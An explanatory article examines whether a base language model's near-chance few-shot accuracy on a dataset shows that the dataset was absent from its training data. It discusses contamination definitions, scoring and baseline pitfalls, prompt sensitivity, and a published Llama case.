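# Using near-chance few-shot accuracy of base language models as evidence that a dataset was absent from their training data

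## What the check is and why researchers use it

Researchers test language models on evaluation datasets, which are collections of questions with known answers. A model's score is hard to interpret if the questions, and perhaps the answers, were in its training data. Outsiders can seldom search that data, so some use an indirect check. They give the dataset to the model's base version, which was trained only to predict text, and if its accuracy is close to chance, they conclude that the dataset was probably not in the training data.

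In a made-up example, a team writes 3,000 new questions, each with two possible answers, and sets aside 1,000 for testing. For each test question, the team shows a model four solved questions followed by the test question and records its answer. The model gets 508 right, or 50.8%, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 47.7% to 53.9%, which is consistent with guessing. The team then trains a copy of the model on the other 2,000 questions and their answers, and the copy gets 85% of the test questions right. The team concludes in its paper that the original model cannot have seen the dataset, because otherwise it would have scored above chance.

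### The basic terms

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text while a training program adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Much of this text comes from the web. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) report in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up over 80% of the training data for two early models, GPT-3 and LLaMA.

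A base model has been pretrained, without any tuning to follow instructions or act as an assistant. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a bare question with another question instead of an answer. Researchers therefore use a few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples ("shots") before the question so that the most likely continuation is an answer in the same format. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which is a further, smaller round of training on examples of a particular task. In this case, the examples are the dataset's questions with their gold labels, the answers that the dataset counts as correct.

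The chance baseline is the accuracy a model could reach without knowing anything about the individual questions. With two equally common answers it is 50%, and with four it is 25%. If 70% of the answers in a yes/no dataset are "no", always answering "no" scores 70%, so the baseline is 70%. A score is near chance when its uncertainty interval includes the baseline or lies just above it.

### Questions with and without their answers

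Contamination is the presence of an evaluation dataset, or part of it, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally when a dataset's creators post it online, a web crawler copies the page, and a developer trains a model on the crawled data.

Li and colleagues distinguish input contamination, where the training data contain only the question, from input-and-label contamination, where they contain the question with its correct answer. To estimate how common each is, they searched the web for the test questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and checked whether Common Crawl held the matching pages. For MMLU, a benchmark drawn from academic exams, they found 4,077 of 13,987 questions in Common Crawl, 3,399 with the answer and 678 without. Across all six benchmarks, about 13% of the questions they found appeared without the answer. The true share may be higher, because each search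 query included the correct answer and so favoured pages that gave it.

Whether a model has read the answers or only the questions matters a great deal for a check based on accuracy. A model that has read only the questions cannot have memorised which option is right, although familiarity with the subject matter and wording may still help it a little. Most of the models that Li and colleagues tested did best on questions that appeared on the web together with their answers.

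Other researchers use different names for the two kinds of contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that pretrained models on one kind or the other, labelled "text-only" and "ground-truth" contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, use a narrower definition, which requires a leak of information about the correct label of at least one test example. They class training on the questions alone as transductive learning, an older term for training that includes test inputs without labels, though they still expect it to improve scores. A definition in *FictionalQA* (2025) is narrower in a different way, because it counts a leak only if it inflates performance. Anyone who calls a dataset "uncontaminated" therefore needs to say which definition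 they are using, since a corpus that contained every question in the dataset could still qualify under the definition of Palavalli and colleagues.

The leaked copy may also look different from the test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the model's training data contained 132 Winograd schemas (short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) in a different format from the researchers' prompts.

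### Why outsiders cannot simply look

The obvious way to determine whether a model was trained on a dataset is to search its training data, which requires access to that data. *Test of Time* (2025) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from open-data models, whose training data are also public. Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, even when they release the weights. Researchers can run and fine-tune a model with downloaded weights, but the weights do not include a list of the training documents.

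*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that the public could learn how far the training data overlapped with the test data for nine of them. Four had openly licensed training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap statistics and a method. There is little sign of improvement since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap, not even IBM, which scored 95 overall. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may come from changes to the index, which replaced more than half of its indicators and made several others stricter. The finding on overlap does not depend on that comparison, and it applies to the models that researchers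 tend to use for this check. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) could not inspect the pretraining corpus of Meta's Llama models, so in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* they offered indirect evidence that contamination was "less worrying". They began with base-model scores, which they described as close to random guessing.

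### Why the check uses a base model

A chat model is trained further after pretraining, and a dataset can enter at any of these later stages. The stages can be large. Wen and colleagues cite nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements for the Llama 2 chat models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, defines contamination in terms of the pretraining corpus but adds that the problem is not confined to pretraining.

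An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much late exposure can raise scores. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, about 13,700 examples in all. On those six benchmarks, the first copy averaged 42.5% and the second 53.3%. Released models also show signs of late exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated what appeared to be rules from a benchmark's hidden tests that were not in the model's instructions. Its predecessor did so on one task.

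A high score from a chat model could come from test items leaked at any training stage or from legitimate training on similar tasks, and the score alone can't show which. Testing the base model excludes the effects of later training stages. It also suits researchers who plan to do their own fine-tuning, since they will start from the base model. But the result applies only to the base model, because a developer could still have trained on the test items when turning it into a chat model.

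Calling a model "base" also doesn't guarantee that its training data excluded benchmark questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test in which four public base models received few-shot prompts and could keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of the test questions in OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, along with options and correct answers that were not in the prompt. The other three models reproduced none.

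### Was it there, and did it matter?

Researchers use the check to determine whether the dataset was in the training data (membership) and whether exposure to it raised the scores (inflation). These two questions are easy to confuse.

People who hold the corpus can look for overlap with the test questions, then test whether it affected accuracy. *HRM-Text* (2026), a paper on a small language model of the same name, describes such an analysis. It first looks for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), that appear in both the test questions and the pretraining data. It then groups the questions by how much of each one matched, and tests whether accuracy differed between the groups by more than chance variation would explain. The larger model showed a significant effect on one reading benchmark, DROP, with matches of 13 tokens, but none with matches of 20. The smaller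 model showed no significant effect at either length.

Benchmark examples often appear in training data without clearly raising a model's accuracy on them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of its benchmarks as possibly contaminated, but in most cases accuracy barely changed when those examples were left out. The paper concluded that either its matching had flagged far too many examples or contamination had little effect. Li and colleagues found 29% of MMLU in Common Crawl and no consistent gain on those questions, but they found gains of up to 14% on the contaminated part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Deliberately contaminating Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't raise its score on every benchmark either. The contaminated and clean copies both scored 77.5% on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems.

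A near-chance score is much better suited to the question about inflation. Write *A* for the accuracy that the researchers observed, *A*₀ for the accuracy that the same model would have had without exposure, and *c* for the chance baseline. Inflation is then *A* − *A*₀. If the unexposed model would have done at least as well as a guesser, so that *A*₀ ≥ *c*, it follows that

*A* − *A*₀ ≤ *A* − *c*.

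In the made-up case, the right-hand side is 0.8 percentage points, or 3.9 at the top of the uncertainty interval, so whatever the model had read barely raised its score on this test. The assumption can fail on datasets built around popular misconceptions, where an unexposed model might score below 50% and exposure might raise it only to 50%. The bound also applies only to one model with one prompt. It does not cover the fine-tuned copy's 85%, because fine-tuning might bring out memorised answers that the prompt did not.

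No comparable piece of arithmetic leads from a low score to the absence of the dataset. For that, researchers need an additional assumption.

### The inference as an argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning about membership is as follows.

1. With a given few-shot prompt, the base model scores near chance on the dataset.
2. If the dataset had been in the model's training data, the model would have scored above chance on it with that prompt.
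3. Therefore the dataset was not in the model's training data.

The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Premise 1 is a measurement, which other people can repeat with more questions or different examples. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, a claim about what would have happened in a training run that, if the conclusion is right, never took place. The team in the example did nothing to test this claim. The fine-tuned copy's 85% only makes it unlikely that the first score was low because the questions were unanswerable or the labels were noise.

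*Task Contamination* (2023) reports that on classification tasks where contamination was impossible, language models rarely did significantly better than a baseline of always giving the most common answer. This is evidence that unseen datasets tended to produce low scores, but it doesn't support premise 2, which needs seen datasets to produce high scores. Neither claim implies the other. The finding is also dated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base averaged 78.0 on the 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, and still averaged 76.5 when the researchers gave it no credit for any example it had recited. Base models now do well on many questions that they show no sign of having memorised, so an above-chance score alone is weak evidence of exposure.

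Premise 2 holds only if three conditions are met. First, training must have left a usable trace of the correct answers, which input-only contamination cannot do directly. Second, the prompt must bring out that trace, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change a base model's accuracy. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues added four examples with randomly chosen labels to a zero-shot prompt, and accuracy rose by roughly 10 points on one of the datasets that Wen and colleagues had used and 13 on another. Third, the trace must cover enough questions to shift the average. In the made-up case, a model that had memorised 50 of the 1,000 test answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 52.5%, which is inside the interval that the team took as a sign of no exposure.

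## How the check is run on an untuned model

To obtain the score in premise 1, researchers have to choose a model, a prompt format, a scoring method and a baseline. Some of these choices can produce a near-chance score whatever the model was trained on.

### Choosing models and setting examples aside

For each model, the researchers note the training cutoff, the date after which its developer collected no more training text. If a dataset came out after the cutoff, exposure is already unlikely and the score adds little. The check is mainly useful for older datasets and for models with an unknown cutoff. *Task Contamination* compares 12 models on 16 classification datasets, which makes 192 pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it came out afterward.

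A model may still have been trained on a dataset released after its data collection date, though. FOMC, a dataset of US Federal Reserve statements, came out after the GPT-3 models' collection dates, yet later versions of GPT-3 did notably well on it. The paper's explanation is that the dataset's creators had tried it on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and that OpenAI may have trained on their queries. Researchers who run a downloaded model on their own machines avoid this risk.

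Researchers running the check also need to make sure that the model is untuned, because "base model" can also mean any model that someone goes on to fine-tune. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) call GPT-4.1 their base model because they fine-tuned it, but OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions.

The next step is to divide the dataset into test items and a pool of examples for the prompt. No item can be in both, or the model could copy the answer. Different items can also reveal each other's answers. TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, lists several answers to each question, and researchers can turn each answer into its own true-or-false item. A prompt example showing that one answer is true may then reveal that a rival answer in the test is false. Items that share a question should therefore all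 go in the test set or all in the pool. If several models are tested, their prompts should use the same examples, as in the experiments in *Task Contamination*.

### Fixing the prompt format

Because a base model continues text, the prompt has to stop where the answer would come next. Wen and colleagues, whose work on Llama is the main published case, turned three datasets into true-or-false judgements. Each item contained a question or request and a claim about it, then ended with "I think this Claim is", so that the next word should be "True" or "False". The solved examples in a few-shot prompt follow the same pattern.

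A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples, so it has to make the permitted answers clear in some other way. For SST-2, a set of film-review snippets labelled positive or negative, the example prompt in *Task Contamination* includes an instruction to classify the sentiment but doesn't list the two labels. The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, scored 0.3% zero-shot. Always giving the more common label would have scored 50.9%, so unfamiliarity with the reviews can't explain the result. With solved examples in the prompt, davinci scored 91.7%.

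### Turning the output into a score

When each label is a single token, researchers can compare the probabilities the model gives each label as the next token. If "True" gets 30% and "False" gets 20%, they record "True", even if the model gives the other 50% to unrelated words. This gives every item a valid answer, but a model may favour one label regardless of the question. If it always gives "True" a much higher probability than "False", small differences between items will never change the recorded answer, and the score will equal the share of true items.

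For longer answer options, researchers can calculate how likely the model is to produce each option in full. If *q* is the prompt and the option *o* consists of the tokens *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, then

log *P*(*o* | *q*) = Σₜ log *P*(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁), with *t* running from 1 to *n*.

Each extra token can only lower an option's total log-probability, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Some researchers therefore divide the total by the number of tokens, and this can change the answer. Suppose one option has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The totals, in natural logarithms, are −1.39 and −2.04, so the short option scores higher. The averages per token are −0.69 and −0.51, which puts the long option ahead. Researchers should choose one rule before they see the scores, so that they can't pick the one that gives the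 result they want.

The remaining method is to let the model write an answer and compare it with the gold label. It suits open questions, which have no list of options. It requires a rule for where the answer ends, because a base model may answer a few-shot prompt and then continue with more questions and answers in the same format, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* notes.

Strictly comparing a model's output with the correct answer can make bad formatting look like ignorance. In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage*, Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch, each on one kind of text, and tested them on logic problems with three possible answers (PROVED, DISPROVED and UNKNOWN). The prompt contained three solved examples. A model trained on Python code scored 34%, about chance, while a model trained on FineWeb, a collection of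 web pages, scored 0%. In one sample output the FineWeb model answered "CONTAIN", and in another it gave a permitted label and then repeated text from the prompt over and over. The Python model may have been no better at logic, only better at sticking to the three labels.

The same problem affects some of the results in *Task Contamination*. On NewsMTSC-MT, a dataset about sentiment in news articles, the open model Fairseq MoE scored 0.0% zero-shot and 0.1% few-shot, against a baseline of 50.7%. The dataset came out after the model's training data was collected, so this is one of the cases where a model failed to beat the baseline on unseen material. But a model that rarely gives a usable answer would fail on familiar material too. Researchers who score generated text should therefore report the share of outputs that were valid answers.

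Scoring can be more lenient. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used GPT-4o to judge whether each response matched the correct answer in *FineTuneBench*, a test of whether commercial fine-tuning services can teach models new facts. They found that GPT-4o missed far fewer correct responses than exact matching did. Lenient scoring can also accept wrong answers, which makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is.

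### Setting the baseline

Researchers have to set the baseline by counting the gold labels in the exact test set they use. In the few-shot results in *Task Contamination*, four models (GPT-J, OPT, Alpaca and Vicuna) each scored exactly 72.8% on CREPE, a dataset of questions that may rest on false assumptions. That is also the share of CREPE items with the most common label, so the models almost certainly gave that label every time. Against a 50% baseline, their scores would have looked like evidence that the models had been exposed to the dataset. Researchers can detect this pattern by counting how often each model gives each label.

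The scoring rule can also change the baseline. Wen, Si and colleagues asked models which of two research ideas had worked better in experiments. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted the prediction as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first idea would score zero. One that always picked the idea with the longer description would score about 50%, if length had nothing to do with success.

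GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the best of ten zero-shot prompts. Wen, Si and colleagues describe this as near chance, but that may understate the model's ability. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, for example, and those pairs counted as errors, it would have been right on about 65% of the others. Interpreting the score requires knowing how often the model's two predictions for each pair agreed.

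After setting the baseline, the researchers compare it with the model's score and that score's uncertainty interval. If they draw the prompt examples at random, they also need to repeat the evaluation with other draws.

### A published case: Llama and three public datasets

Wen and colleagues wanted to show that a base model can learn a task from its own labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that do not contradict each other and are each easy to predict from the rest, then fine-tunes the model on them. This gave 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA and 77.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, compared with 92.0% and 78.1% for gold labels.

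The researchers thought at first that these results were too good to be true. To make sure they hadn't accidentally trained on the gold labels, they ran the algorithm on a copy of the data without labels, and one coauthor reproduced the findings with separate code and another model. These precautions could not rule out that Llama had memorised the answers during pretraining. All three datasets were public well before July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, the version used in the experiments.

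The indirect evidence that the authors offered against contamination is in an appendix, which begins with the base models' scores.

| Dataset | What the model judges | Base model | Test items | Zero-shot accuracy (95% interval) | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether an answer is true | Llama 3.1 70B | 1,000 | 60% (56.9–63.0%) | 92.0%, gold labels |
| Alpaca | Whether one response is better than another | Llama 3.1 70B | 933 | 50% (46.8–53.2%) | 65.5%, ordinary human labels |
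| GSM8K | Whether a solution is correct | Llama 3.1 8B | 2,971 | 48% (46.2–49.8%) | 78.1%, gold labels |

The intervals are calculated from the rounded scores and the numbers of test items, assuming the items are independent. The Alpaca figure in the last column is not directly comparable with the other two, because each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people.

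These scores are zero-shot, so this is not the usual few-shot check. The prompt was one that Anthropic had optimised to make a base model behave like an assistant. Even so, the scores may be low for a reason unrelated to contamination. The paper explains that the algorithm starts with a few randomly labelled examples because a model with no examples "lacks sufficient context to understand the task" and performs almost at random. If that is right, Llama might have scored about as badly on a dataset it had seen. The gains that Shrivastava and colleagues got from randomly labelled examples support this explanation. It is also debatable whether 60% on TruthfulQA counts as near chance.

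One of Wen and colleagues' three further arguments was that they had turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false tasks, so the items differed from the originals. This is more convincing for GSM8K, where Llama judged solutions written by language models. Those exact items were therefore new, although a model that remembered the answer to a problem could still use it to check a solution. In TruthfulQA, the claims were the benchmark's own answer options in a new format.

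The reformatting also weakens the argument from low scores. The more the new format prevents a model from using what it remembers of the original dataset, the weaker a low score is as evidence that the model never saw the original.

The authors also base an argument on their choice of model. They cite earlier research in which Qwen models improved on benchmarks even when the researchers rewarded their answers at random, which Wen and colleagues attribute to leaked test data. Llama models did not improve in this way. This makes serious contamination of Llama somewhat less likely in general, but a model family can still be contaminated on particular benchmarks.

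The paper's last argument came from a separate experiment that used its method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper states that the experiment's data were not in that model's pretraining corpus. Most of the authors worked at Anthropic, which developed the model, so their statement is better evidence than any test score. The experiment shows that the method can work without contamination, but not whether Llama had seen the three public datasets.

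The paper presents these four arguments only as reasons to worry less that the datasets were in Llama's training data. Citing it as proof that they were absent overstates its claim.

### Checking whether facts are new to a model

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, used low scores for a somewhat different purpose. They were testing whether models can reason with facts they have just memorised in fine-tuning, so they needed facts the models did not already know. They turned facts from two large databases, one biomedical and one academic, into short questions, such as which protein interacts with MRE11 (the answer is ATRX).

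Before any fine-tuning, six base models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and three from the Llama 3 family, answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each database. They scored between 3.8% and 4.9% on the biomedical questions and between 5.0% and 6.0% on the academic ones. Larger models did no better. On the biomedical questions, Qwen2.5 scored 4.2% with 1.5 billion parameters and 4.4% with 7 billion, and Llama scored 4.9% with 1 billion and 4.8% with 8 billion.

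Comparing models of different sizes helps because larger models usually memorize more of their training data. If the facts had been common in that data, the scores should have risen with size. A wider range of models would make the test more informative, since even an 8-billion-parameter model might not memorize facts that appeared only once or twice.

These scores are low but well above chance. The biomedical database has 22,193 entries, so a model that named one at random would almost never be right. The lowest score is 3.8% (95% interval 2.8% to 5.2%). The models may have known some of the facts or guessed well from the wording, especially where a question had several accepted answers. The paper concludes that the base models "do not know the injected facts in advance", which holds for most of the facts but not necessarily all.

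The facts come from real scientific records, and many were probably online in some form when the developers collected their training data. A low score is still good evidence for Dai and colleagues' purpose, because their experiment depended mainly on whether the models could already answer the questions, and the score measures that directly.

### Removing items that the model already answers

Researchers can remove the few items that the base model answers correctly. In the experiments that taught a model only the facts behind one question, Dai and colleagues discarded the question if the base model could already supply any of those facts. This is stricter than requiring a low average score.

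Wu and colleagues combined this kind of filtering with publication dates. They collected about 2,000 Associated Press articles from September 2024, after the training cutoffs of all five models in their study, and had GPT-4o write a question and answer about each. After a quality check, they asked GPT-4o the questions and removed any it answered correctly. This left 277 questions, and they used a random sample of 50. All five models were commercial products that their developers had tuned, so this was not a test of base models. The researchers also filtered the questions using only GPT-4o's answers, and relied on the dates for the other four models.

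For a second dataset, Wu and colleagues invented 25 people with randomly generated names such as Falekefud Rabajevu and gave each an age, a job and other attributes. No model could have read about them, yet before fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini answered only 38% of the yes-or-no questions about them correctly, less than the 50% expected from guessing. An unexposed model can therefore score below chance even when no popular misconception is involved.

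Filtering works well for open questions, where lucky guesses are rare, but badly for questions with two options. If a model knows nothing about 1,000 true-or-false items, it will get about 500 right by luck, and the filter will remove them. The remaining items may also be unbalanced. For example, if the model always answers "True", the filter leaves only the false items. And since the filter keeps only items the model got wrong, the model will score zero on them if it gives the same answers again, so researchers can't present that score as evidence that the model never saw the dataset.

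### Other arguments from low scores

Some researchers use low scores to argue only that contamination had little effect. *Lost in the Logic* (2024) tested language models on logic games from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Its author accepted that some of the questions had probably been in the training data, since OpenAI had disclosed that 39% of the LSAT items it tested GPT-4 on were in that model's training data. But the models' accuracy was low, so the author was confident that any contamination had a limited effect on the results. The author also moved the correct answer to each of the five positions and compared the average accuracy across positions with the accuracy when the answer was in its original position. A model that had memorised the published questions should do better with the original order.

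Low overlap with existing text can play a similar role to low accuracy. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in passages from public sources and checked whether they reproduced the original wording. Only 1,624 of 1,279,880 responses (0.13%) exceeded the study's overlap threshold. The paper concludes that copying from the training data does not explain most of its results, but acknowledges that formal membership tests would give stronger guarantees.

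High scores can also be used as evidence that a model saw a dataset in training. *LastingBench* (2025) removed the accompanying passages from questions that are meant to be answerable only with them. GPT-4o still gave the exact answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, which the paper interprets as a strong sign that the model had memorised parts of the dataset. However, HotpotQA asks about facts from Wikipedia, and a model could have learned many of them without seeing the benchmark.

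*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for data on chemical properties. It measured how well each model's zero-shot predictions ranked the molecules, searched a pretraining corpus for the same molecules, and tested whether the models reproduced the digits of the published values. On three datasets, the search found none of the test molecules, and the models did not reproduce digits more often than expected. Yet the rank correlation between their predictions and the true values was as high as 0.83, where guessing would give about zero. The models had evidently learned enough chemistry to predict well for molecules whose measurements they had not memorised.

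## How the number of examples and the prompt change the score

Changing the prompt can change the score in premise 1, sometimes from chance to well above it, even though the model's training data stays the same. A low score from one prompt with one number of examples may therefore reflect the prompt more than the training data.

### What the examples do

The solved examples in a few-shot prompt show a base model the task, the answer format and the possible answers. With enough examples, some models can also learn how to get from a question to its answer.

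Examples in the prompt change the format of a model's answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave three base models examples with the labels "very positive" and "very negative". The models then assigned "very" a probability of 74% to 98% as the next word, compared with less than 0.1% when the prompt had no examples.

In another of Liu's experiments, eight examples described animals, each labeled with one of five nonsense words, such as "foo" or "vex", instead of "dog" or "cat". When the next description was of a dog, four models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and gave the nonsense words a combined 42% to 67%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers.

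Randomly drawn examples can lower a score by leaving out a label. If a dataset has four equally common labels, only 9% of prompts with four random examples will contain all four, compared with 62% of prompts with eight. When Liu left one of four animals out of the examples, the probability of that animal's name was 1.6 to 9.4 times lower than with balanced examples. The effect is probably weaker when each question lists its own options.

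Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish recognising a task from learning one. A model that sees film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" can recognise sentiment classification, which it met often in pretraining, even if some of the labels are wrong. If it does nothing more than recognise the task, its prediction depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired:

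*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ}).

*x* is the test input, *y* is its predicted label, and *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the inputs and labels of the examples. In task learning, the pairing matters because the model uses it to work out which inputs get which label.

To separate the two, Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of many sizes on 16 classification datasets. Some prompts had correct labels and others had random ones. A third kind had no instructions and used arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols as labels, reassigned for each test item, so a model could do well only by learning from the prompt which label stood for which class.

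With random labels and only eight examples, even models with 350 million parameters beat guessing, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. But accuracy with random labels barely rose with larger models or more examples. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did about equally well regardless of the number of examples, while the largest improved steadily with more examples. At 16 examples, the largest OPT model and GPT-3's davinci matched the accuracy they had reached with correct, meaningful labels. Accuracy rose more slowly on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

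Factors other than model size also affect how much a model gains from its examples. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining. Two base models of the same size may therefore benefit differently from the same prompt.

A few examples may be enough to make a familiar kind of task clear. If the dataset uses an unusual labelling rule, four examples may be far too few, and a small model may not learn the rule however many examples it sees.

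### The Llama datasets with examples added

Wen and colleagues cited Llama's low zero-shot scores as evidence against contamination. Shrivastava and colleagues tested the same Llama 3.1 base models on the same datasets to find out why Internal Coherence Maximization works so well. In one of their simplest methods, they sampled training items, labeled a random half "True" and the other half "False", and put them in the prompt. They then compared the probabilities of the two words after each test item.

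Random labels carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many gold-labelled examples:

share recovered = (*A*_random − *A*_zero) / (*A*_gold − *A*_zero),

where each *A* is an accuracy. On GSM8K, four randomly labelled examples gave about 61%, some 10 points above the zero-shot score, and gold labels gave about 68% with 16 examples. From these rounded figures, random labels recovered 10 of 17 points, or 59%. In the post's main comparison, which used two randomly labelled examples, the share ranged from 53% to 93% across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

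On TruthfulQA, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 13 points. On Alpaca, one such example brought accuracy within a point of few-shot prompting with gold labels. Llama was already able to do much better on all three datasets than it did zero-shot.

These gains make the low zero-shot scores weak evidence against contamination. On GSM8K, where half the test solutions are correct, the model in the new experiments scored about 51% zero-shot, which is close to chance, but 68% with a better prompt. The improvement is not evidence of exposure either, since a model with some general ability in school maths would also do better once the task was clear.

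Another fault in the original prompt was a space at the end. Llama's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually attaches a space to the front of the word that follows, so a prompt that ends in a space is unusual in training text, except before numbers. In the post's illustration, the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with "1300KM from Spain" when there is an extra space. The most likely next tokens after the datasets' zero-shot prompts were also mostly numbers. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with randomly labelled examples more. The space therefore explained only a small part of the low zero-shot scores, but it also reduced the benefit of adding examples.

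Random labels don't always help. Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a dataset of paired blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, where the model judges which post the man wrote. Llama scored about 75% zero-shot and about 78% with many gold-labelled examples, but significantly less than 75% with random labels. They don't explain why, but the task may already have been clear without examples, so the wrong labels could only mislead the model. In Liu's test with four animals, accuracy was 45% to 73% with random labels, compared with 78% to 92% with correct, balanced labels.

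Zero-shot scores on the blog dataset also differed between teams. Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% for the same model, 10 points lower than Shrivastava and colleagues, who suspect that differences in prompt format explain part of the gap.

Shrivastava and colleagues used the model's own predictions as labels to get closer to the results with gold labels. They put its zero-shot predictions into prompts with eight examples, then used the new predictions as labels in prompts with 128. One round matched gold labels on the blog dataset, while GSM8K needed at least two to improve much. When the researchers also corrected predictions that contradicted each other, the method closed 83% to 100% of the gap on the three main datasets. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may be spurious, because the rule for spotting contradictions there relied on the gold labels.

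The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the models. Training on labels from randomly labelled prompts recovered 62% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on gold labels. With corrected, repeated predictions, it recovered 91% to 99%.

These results come from training sets of about 2,000 items, the size that Wen and colleagues used. With about 30,000 items, training on gold labels gained roughly another 10 points. Methods without gold labels gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that large fine-tuning runs probably teach a model something new, while small ones mostly elicit what it can already do. A high score after fine-tuning on 30,000 items is therefore weaker evidence that the base model already had the ability than the same score after fine-tuning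 on 2,000.

### Small changes in format

The trailing space is one of many small details that can affect a score. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between examples, testing 30 characters, including the line break, on instruction-tuned models. The results on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, were as follows:

| Model | Lowest accuracy (separator) | Highest accuracy (separator) |
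|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (line break) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (not listed here) |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) |

Llama 3.1 70B scored highest with an exclamation mark as the separator. GPT-4o had the widest range of scores, but that range depends on a few low-scoring separators, since its average across all separators was 69.3%.

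These models had all been through further training, so the figures for base models may differ. Still, with the same questions and examples, Gemma's lowest score is close to chance and its highest is about twice as high. Adding examples didn't solve the problem. On Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy could range from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, and Su and colleagues found large differences throughout the range they tested, from two examples to ten. Naming the separator in a line at the top of the prompt did help, raising Llama 3.1 70B's average accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 52.2% to 77.8%.

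Researchers should try several prompt formats. They can also test each format on a dataset that the model should handle well. If the model scores near chance there too, the format is probably the cause.

### Order and label bias

Early studies of few-shot prompting found that models often favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the question. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-3 tended to choose the most common label in the examples, the label of the last example, or a label that was a common word. Lu and colleagues then showed that reordering the examples could change accuracy greatly, and that the best order often differed between models. *Beyond Performance* (2024), a paper on measuring the problem, uses the term "label bias" for a model's built-in preference for certain answers.

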